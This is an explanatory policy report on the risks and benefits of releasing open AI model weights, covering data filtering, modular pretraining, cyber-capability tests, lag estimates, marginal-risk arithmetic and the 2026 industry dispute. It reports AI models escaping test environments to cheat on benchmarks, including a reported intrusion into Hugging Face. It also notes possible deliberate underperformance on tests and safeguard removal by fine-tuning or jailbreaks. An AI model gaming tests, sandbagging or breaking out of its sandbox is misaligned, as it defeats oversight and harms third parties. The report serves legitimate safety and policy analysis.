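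Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Another defence prevented this, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage with a search tool could simply read it. That is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where a capable model might help a novice see which ones matter. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested how well a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can compensate by searching.

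The gpt-oss study found less evidence that filtering works. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn most of a subject from half the usual text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of it.

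Anthropic notes that filtering also requires a developer to train two models if it wants one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for everybody else, which is too expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes an alternative that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small module to the main network for each sensitive subject. During training, the virology module always learns from virology text, but the rest of the network does so only some of the time. Removing the module afterwards removes much of what the model knew about virology. A developer could therefore publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version to vetted users as a hosted service.

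Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match the tested model on the subject / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0 means complete removal. In a small trial on children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on the topics meant to be kept. On one topic meant to be removed, it scored 0.61, and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.65. Both scores were well above 0, probably because stories on different topics have so much in common.

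The team also trained a model with 800 million weights on real text, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing modules worked about as well as filtering and required one training run instead of five. In further experiments on models with up to 5 billion weights, removing a module reduced performance on its subject more as the models grew, while performance on the retained subjects stayed close to normal. These results are hopeful, but Kimi K3 is more than 500 times larger than the biggest of these models, and Anthropic had not used the method in its products when the research came out in July 2026.

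The imagined attackers in these studies were also very unequal:

| Study | Model | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's best training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars | Refusals nearly vanished, biology improved, hacking hardly changed |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered, 6.9 billion weights | About 305 million tokens of text and 17 hours on two chips | Knowledge of the filtered subject stayed low |
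| Roland and colleagues | Modular, up to 5 billion weights | About half a million tokens for each removed subject | Resisted about as well as filtered models |

Roland and colleagues tested their method against an attacker with about one six-hundredth as much text as the attacker in O'Brien and colleagues' study. They say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of what is missing, even from a filtered model. Neither study shows that its method would withstand an attacker as strong as the one in the gpt-oss study.

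### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published a rare comparison of a very large model with and without filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at hacking during this training, although Moonshot hadn't tried to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It removed both before training the version it meant to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

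Moonshot then measured the effect using its own test, which is based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
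| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without filtering, the extra training would have raised the score by 57 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. That doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but an attacker needs only one working method, and a model that succeeds four times out of five is very useful for finding it.

The result suggests that filtering removes hacking skill less cleanly than it removes knowledge of biology. Breaking into software draws on the same abilities as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those. Casper and colleagues had already listed this overlap as an unsolved problem. However, Moonshot filtered only the later training data. Anything K3 had learned about security before then was already in the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well filtering from the start of training would work.

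The published score also covers only the model as Moonshot shipped it, before any changes an attacker might make. The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what someone with suitable data and enough computing power could restore. This matters for Moonshot's own rule. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the rule as an aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's figures, the released version is also behind DeepSeek's open model, but a fully restored version would be ahead of it. Because the rule refers only to what other models can do, it would let Moonshot release weights with almost any capability a few months after a competitor had offered that capability as a hosted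 service.

Outsiders can't rerun Moonshot's internal test, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested K3.1 Pro on its own simulated networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. The two performed about equally on three new networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest network. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the counts for one network, where K3.1 Pro finished the whole attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two, too few tries to rank them. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't need to remove any safeguards. Even after the filtering, the model could sometimes take over a defended simulated network by itself.

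AISI published these results on 8 December, about five weeks after the weights came out and too late to affect the release. Outside testers were faster with Moonshot's previous model, K3, which became available as a hosted service on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, came out before the weights did. The Decoder reported that the institutes found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did nothing to prevent its use for hacking.

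### How a test can mislead

A published model can become more capable after it is tested. Moonshot more than doubled K3's score on the exploit test within about three months by training it further. Moonshot has far more expertise and computing power than most attackers, but K3's weights are public, and other well-funded groups could try something similar. Even a careful test of K3 in July that limited the attacker to a few million dollars might have underestimated how much the model could improve.

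Better software around a model can also improve its performance. Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising ideas too early. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which results improved when software kept track of progress and divided the work among several agents. Someone could build such software for gpt-oss years after its release without changing the weights.

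Test scores can be wrong even at the time of testing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their four-option biology test, where random guessing should score 25%, so they removed the questions that were easiest to game. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to prevent this, and it saw no cheating.

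For a release decision, underestimating a model's capabilities is more worrying than overestimating them. A model that recognised a test might do badly on purpose or behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Training the model hard on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did, should make this less likely because the training rewards success. It does not rule it out, so a tester who gets a surprisingly low score should find out why before relying on it.

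A mistaken pass on a safety test also matters more for open weights, because the developer cannot recall them. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which by early 2026 had more than three million downloads a month. The test covers only the tools and training methods available at the time, so a cautious developer would want the altered model to score well below the danger level.

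### Closed models' safeguards fail too

Defenders of open weights can reply that this standard is one-sided because it assumes that an open model's safeguards will fail, when closed models' safeguards fail too. Casper and colleagues agree that both kinds of model can be vulnerable to jailbreaks, and hosted fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, as it did with GPT-4. If an attacker can already get the same help from a hosted model, publishing an equally capable one adds less danger than testing the altered model alone would suggest.

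OpenAI partly allowed for this in the gpt-oss study. In biology, it compared the altered model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what someone might get from the hosted o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. That is a generous assumption about attackers, who would have to get past the hosted model's refusals and avoid losing their accounts, neither of which is a problem for someone who downloads an altered open model.

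How much this difference matters depends on how well a company protects its hosted model, which testers can measure. Playing the same attacker each time, they could try to misuse the hosted model with all its safeguards and the open model with none, then compare how far they get. Anthropic, which sells closed models, argued in July 2026 that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". If testers could bypass the hosted model's safeguards in an afternoon, its owner would have a weak case for calling a rival's open release reckless.

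## Estimating how much one release adds to the danger

A model can do alarmingly well on such tests and still add little danger if people can already do the same harm in other ways. LLaMA would write a plea for money from a supposed son, but a fraudster could write one without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond the risk from existing models and other tools. To estimate it, someone has to choose a baseline, which describes the world without the release, and different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

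### Choosing a baseline

The broadest comparison is with a world without AI, where an attacker has search engines, textbooks and free hacking tools. This comparison helps judge how dangerous AI is in general, but it overstates what a new model adds because it includes harm that older models already make possible.

Comparing a release with the open-weight models that people can already download gives a closer estimate of what the release itself would change. For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo scores 323 on an index of general ability, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for nearly four weeks when Amazon published Ergo, so Ergo probably gave attackers little that they didn't already have. It may still have added something, because it has well under half as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro and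 therefore needs less memory. A model with a lower general score could also be better at a particular dangerous task.

One trouble with this baseline is that it rises with every release. If ten models in a row each raise the expected harm by 10%, expected harm grows to 2.6 times its original level, although no single release looks alarming. Anyone who uses this baseline should also track the total increase since a fixed date.

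Hosted closed models can also serve as a baseline, but only to the extent that attackers can get past their safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. Some hosted models are also unavailable to most attackers. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders.

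### What the evidence showed in 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, broke the estimate of marginal risk into six steps and tried them on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
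| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already make such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| What open models add | No known successful use by criminals | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, and many have |
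| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because some of the models run on a phone |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools, and attackers gain no dramatic advantage as models improve | People will go on misusing published models even if later ones are safer |

They judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six might have been right about the danger, but they couldn't show by themselves that open models increased it. Several members of the team worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though their finding about images was unfavourable to such models.

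The six steps don't determine whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps provide no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and leave out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Five months later the US government adopted much the same approach. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk from open-weight models as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. The agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and consider restrictions if the added risks came to substantially outweigh the added benefits, but admitted that the government couldn't yet do much of this monitoring.

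NTIA recognised that monitoring might reveal the evidence for a restriction only after the dangerous weights were public, when nobody could recall them. Its partial solution was to test the best closed models, because open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it.

Much of the evidence in both documents is now out of date. On hacking, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models to find software flaws, and assumed that attackers wouldn't gain a dramatic advantage as models improved. Open-weight models can now sometimes take over simulated company networks by themselves, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in tests by the UK's AISI. On biology, NTIA wrote that no model of the time gave more help with weapons than the internet did. AISI has since reported, in its *Frontier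 AI Trends Report*, that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed.

None of this proves that novices can now make weapons, or that NTIA's 2024 advice was wrong at the time. That advice depended on the evidence, so citing it today as a reason to leave open weights alone contradicts its reasoning. The method holds up much better than the findings, and the lag between closed and open models is still the most useful thing to measure.

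### How far open-weight models trail at hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the fullest official estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. The institute tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well. It measured the lag as the time between the open and closed models' release dates.

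One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight would usually need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

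The other tests used simulated networks. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The whole attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new.

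AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. GLM-5.2 fits that range well, but V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The study probably makes the open-weight models look slightly weaker than they are, because AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. AISI treats the comparison on simulated networks as weaker evidence because the networks had no defenders and there were fewer of them than short tasks. When a model got stuck partway through an attack, the testers couldn't always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The results cover only hacking, so they don't support conclusions about biology.

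Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford more attempts is more likely to succeed. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A model that trails by five months but costs about a fortieth as much could be more useful for attacking thousands of small targets.

### Newer estimates

In July, UK AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models have since come close. By December, UK AISI found that the gap had "broadly held", based on Kimi K3.1 Pro's tie with Claude Mythos 5.

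Other groups have measured the lag differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines many hacking tests. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
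| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Hacking in simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to early November |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Ergo | 175 days at release |

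The estimates vary partly because they were made on different dates. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Barry's estimate dates from shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it may already overstate the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also warn that some of the scores behind Barry's estimate come from only a few tests.

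Easy tests can make the lag look shorter than it is. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at building attacks. Harder tests tend to show a clearer lead for closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some long attack scenarios on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. But the best closed models were still clearly ahead on the hardest scenarios, mostly because they were more reliable over a long operation.

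Even if the lag stays steady, the danger can grow, because open-weight and closed models both keep improving. AISI's hardest simulated network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards turned off, broke into it in every completed run. If the lag holds, an open-weight model may be able to do the same in the first half of 2027.

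### A worked example

The lag can go into a simple estimate of the harm that a release adds:

added harm = expected monthly harm × increase from the release × months until an equal model is available anyway

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. As an invented example, suppose that criminals who use AI cause $10 million of expected harm a month, and that publishing a certain model would raise this by 20%, or $2 million a month.

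| Months until an equal model is available | Harm the release adds |
|---|---|
| 6 | $12 million |
| 1 | $2 million |
| 0 | Nothing |

The same model can therefore add seriously to the danger or not at all, depending on what other developers do. The published lags are the right figures to use when the owner of a leading closed model is considering publishing it, since they suggest how long others would otherwise wait for an equal one. A company whose model is already behind should use a shorter time. On Moonshot's own test of exploit-writing, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the wait for that one skill was zero.

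A short lag doesn't always make the added harm small. Suppose another model would create a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm would be $50 million a month, so publishing that model even one month early would add more than four times as much expected harm as publishing the first model six months early. Nobody knows the probability for any real model, and a small change in the guess would affect the estimate far more than any improvement in measuring the lag.

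The formula also assumes that defenders use the time they get. Suppose the first model's extra harm of $2 million a month ends after defenders have worked for eight months. If they can start now, using a hosted version, and attackers get an equal model in six months, the public is exposed for two months and loses $4 million. Publishing the weights today would expose the public for all eight months and cost $16 million, so the release adds $12 million, as before. But if defenders start work only when the weights become public, the public is exposed for eight months either way, and waiting postpones the $16 million of harm without reducing it.

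### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

A common defence of open releases relies on the zero in the table. A developer can argue that keeping its weights secret would protect nobody if a rival is about to publish an equal model.

Suppose three developers each plan to publish an equally dangerous model on the same day, and nobody else will have one for another six months. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing to the danger, because the other two will publish regardless. But if all three held back, the public would avoid the $12 million of harm from the worked example.

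Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but it covers only what that developer can change by acting alone. A regulator with authority over all three should count the whole $12 million, and so should the developers if they could agree to wait. The argument also probably doesn't clear any of them of blame. If three people push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough, none of them can say they had nothing to do with it. NTIA similarly warns that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute one more.

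The argument is stronger when one of the publishers is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. If two of the three developers are American and the third is in a country that won't restrict it, restricting the two American developers prevents nothing in this example. NTIA listed this as a drawback of restrictions, and it is a serious one because so many of the best open-weight models come from China.

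A developer that justifies publishing by arguing that someone else will do it anyway should be able to name that rival. The rival needs a model that matches the developer's in its dangerous capabilities, and must be willing to publish the weights soon. A general expectation that open models will catch up isn't enough, because if they take four months, the release still leaves four months of added harm. The rival may also be waiting to see what the developer does. If each publishes because it expects the other to, both predictions will come true, even though both companies might have preferred to wait.

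A release can also help other developers produce the next dangerous model sooner, because they can study the published weights, train them further or distil them. The formula leaves this out, so it can underestimate the harm even when its estimate of the wait is right.

### Ten well-meaning developers

A dangerous model can be released even if no developer is reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, whether anyone takes it depends on the person who is most optimistic about it.

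Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each tests its model honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its chance of error to about 1%.

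Ten developers is a plausible number, since at least eight companies have already published the weights of large models. The risk can be high even if only one developer is careless. If nine of them have a 1% chance of error and the tenth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one publishes is about 54%.

The assumption of independence is less realistic. Developers often use the same public tests, so a flaw in one test could mislead all of them. If their judgements matched perfectly, the chance of any publication would fall to 10%, but all ten would publish if any did. The true chance for ten such developers probably lies between 10% and 65%. Sharing a bad test could also raise every developer's chance of error above 10%, so agreement between developers is reassuring only if they used different methods.

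Developers also don't decide independently when they watch each other. A developer that sees nine others holding back might wonder what they have found. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend giving weight to other people's judgement like this. Commercial pressure can have the opposite effect, because once one company has published, its competitors have less reason to wait.

The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that someone else will publish, but a developer's own release still adds to the danger. If each of the other nine developers has an independent 10% chance of publishing by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance that one developer's restraint would preserve the full six months, and in the worked example that chance is worth about $4.6 million.

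The same arithmetic can count against strict controls. If ten reviewers each had a veto, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block about 65% of safe models.

### How quickly defenders can respond

Defenders can use the same hacking abilities as attackers, and a lag before a comparable open-weight model is released gives them time to do so. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks by itself. This is the best evidence that defenders can use a lag of a few months, but it comes from the company that ran the programme, and finding a flaw protects people only once they install the fix.

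Fixes can even help attackers for a while. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and had it identify the flaws they repaired. For about $1,000 of computing, the model could build an attack that let a web page read files on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords, without the visitor clicking on anything. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox.

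A browser maker can respond by sending out updates sooner. The owner of an old hospital scanner or a factory control system may wait months for an update, or never get one. An attack that works for only days against browsers could therefore work for years against such machines, so an estimate of marginal risk should treat browsers and slowly updated machines separately. These experiments show what attackers could do but don't measure how often criminals do it.

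Defence is slower in biology because it depends on physical things. Somebody has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Screening orders for synthetic DNA also works poorly if a buyer can turn to a supplier that doesn't screen. A hosted model might speed up some of the research, but it can't protect people the way a software update protects a browser.

Attackers also face physical obstacles. NTIA noted that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part, since someone also has to produce the pathogen. This was reassuring when models mainly repeated what was on the internet. It is less so now that models can help with laboratory work, although advice doesn't supply the equipment or do the work for a novice.

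There is also much less evidence about biology than about hacking. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, but those models are long out of date. AISI's newer results compare models with experts on tests, but don't measure whether a novice with a model can make a virus. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss did about as well on some biology tests as the company's closed o3, so open-weight models may not be far behind closed ones. However, there is an official estimate of the lag for hacking but none for biology.

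A delay of four to seven months may therefore be long enough for defenders to fix much of the software that a new hacking model could attack, if they have the model in the meantime. For a model that helped people make a dangerous virus, the same delay would mostly shorten exposure by a few months, with defences little better at the end. Those months could still matter a great deal because a single attack could kill so many people, but one publisher's mistake would be enough to end the delay early.

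## What is lost when a release is blocked

Keeping a dangerous model's weights secret also keeps them from hospitals, universities and small companies that would have used them well. The loss is how much better off people would be with these weights than with the open-weight models they already have and the hosted services they can pay for.

In another invented example, 10,000 businesses would each save $500 a month by running a new model themselves, and an equal open-weight model will arrive in six months anyway. Blocking the release would cost these businesses $30 million. That is more than the $12 million of harm from the first model in the earlier worked example, so blocking that model would be a mistake. It is much less than the $300 million of expected harm from publishing the second model six months early, which comes from a small chance of a huge disaster. Most of the benefits that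 supporters of open weights describe are harder to value in dollars.

### The dispute of July 2026

Technology companies made the case for open weights to the US government in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within a day K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for website coding, a first for a Chinese model. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models. But K3 cost a fraction as much, and Moonshot had promised to publish the weights.

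Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that some experts, including OpenAI's Dean Ball, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. There were also reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

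Two days later, 25 organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and the first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. By August, the letter had about 270 signatories, including Amazon, AMD and Intel, but not Anthropic.

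The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but that condition is difficult to apply to open weights because nobody can undo a release.

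Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

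| Issue | Industry letter | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Against | Against |
| Competition | Open weights strengthen it | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Customers' control | Open weights increase it | Agrees |
| Developing safeguards | Easier when more people can examine a model | At least as likely to be harder |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Wide access may help attackers more, especially in biology |
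| Distillation | Usually legitimate, with targeted remedies for unlawful cases | Industrial-scale operations need a crackdown |
| Testing | In favour, but silent on whether it should be compulsory | Compulsory before release for sufficiently capable models |

The two sides are closer than they appear in the argument about a ban. Amodei objects to the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories say only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They probably disagree more about models that fail a test. In his statement, Amodei doesn't say what should happen to them. Compulsory testing would achieve little if the owner could publish a failed model anyway, so for the most dangerous models it could amount to a ban on release. The signatories don't say whether they would accept that.

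### Price and competition

Three providers handle about 88% of the requests that US businesses' software sends to AI models, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and signed the letter. Publishing a model adds a competitor to this market and lets any number of hosting companies compete on price to offer it. The savings can be large. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a fortieth as much per task as Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

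Customers who can switch models easily have moved toward Chinese open models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open models' share of usage there rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most companies do, so the whole market may not have moved as far.

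A limit on frontier weights would remove only some of this competition. An owner that couldn't publish its model could still sell cheap hosted access to it, although other companies couldn't host it without the owner's permission. Businesses could keep using less capable open-weight models for routine work. The letter's signatories themselves recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

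Cheap models can also hurt other open developers. CNAS (2026) says Chinese models are displacing American open-source AI developers. This harms those developers, but their customers still gain unless the Chinese companies later raise their prices or stop publishing.

### Control over data and tools

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models themselves. The forum's users valued working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding unannounced updates that change how a system behaves. Because they are enthusiasts, the study is better evidence of why some people want the weights than of how many businesses do.

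In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, which gave businesses a stronger reason to want downloadable weights. A customer that had built a product on Fable had to find a replacement at once, whereas one with its own copy of a model's weights could have kept using that model.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a search-and-rescue drone can't wait for answers from a distant data centre. That is a good reason to publish small models, but it has little to do with Kimi K3, which is too large to run on a drone. A limit that applied only to the most dangerous models would therefore rarely affect such devices.

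Having the weights also gives an organisation less control than it may seem to. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, points out that an organisation with only the weights can't rebuild the model from different training data or with a different design. The original developer may also stop publishing improved versions, leaving the organisation with a model that nobody can take away but that gradually falls behind newer ones.

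### Research by outsiders

Researchers can study a model in more ways when they have its weights. Much of the evidence about how easily people can remove safeguards comes from open-weight models, because researchers can retrain them without asking permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) supports this, reporting that among scientific papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, Chinese developers accounted for 61% of the open-weight choices, mostly Alibaba's Qwen.

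The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and someone fixes them. The technology blog Techdirt (2026) argues that openness has historically led to faster repairs and that Amodei offers little evidence that AI is different.

A programmer can often fix a software flaw with a small change that users have good reason to install, but nobody has a comparable fix for a model whose safeguards come off with a little fine-tuning. Even if one existed, a criminal would keep the old version. Casper and colleagues see clear benefits in open weights but note that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models. Openness therefore probably helps outsiders find problems more than it helps fix them in models already released, though the findings can improve later models. Vetted researchers could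 also do much of the work of finding problems with gated weights.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that defenders need open weights. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) identifies the attackers as two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. According to Uren, the models had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a hacking test.

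According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The attacker used them to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

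According to Brookings, the safeguards on two hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the security team's analysis. With GLM-5.2, the team reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it also didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company.

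One case shows that hosted models can fail a defender in an emergency and that an open-weight model can help, but not how often this happens or whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It added that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

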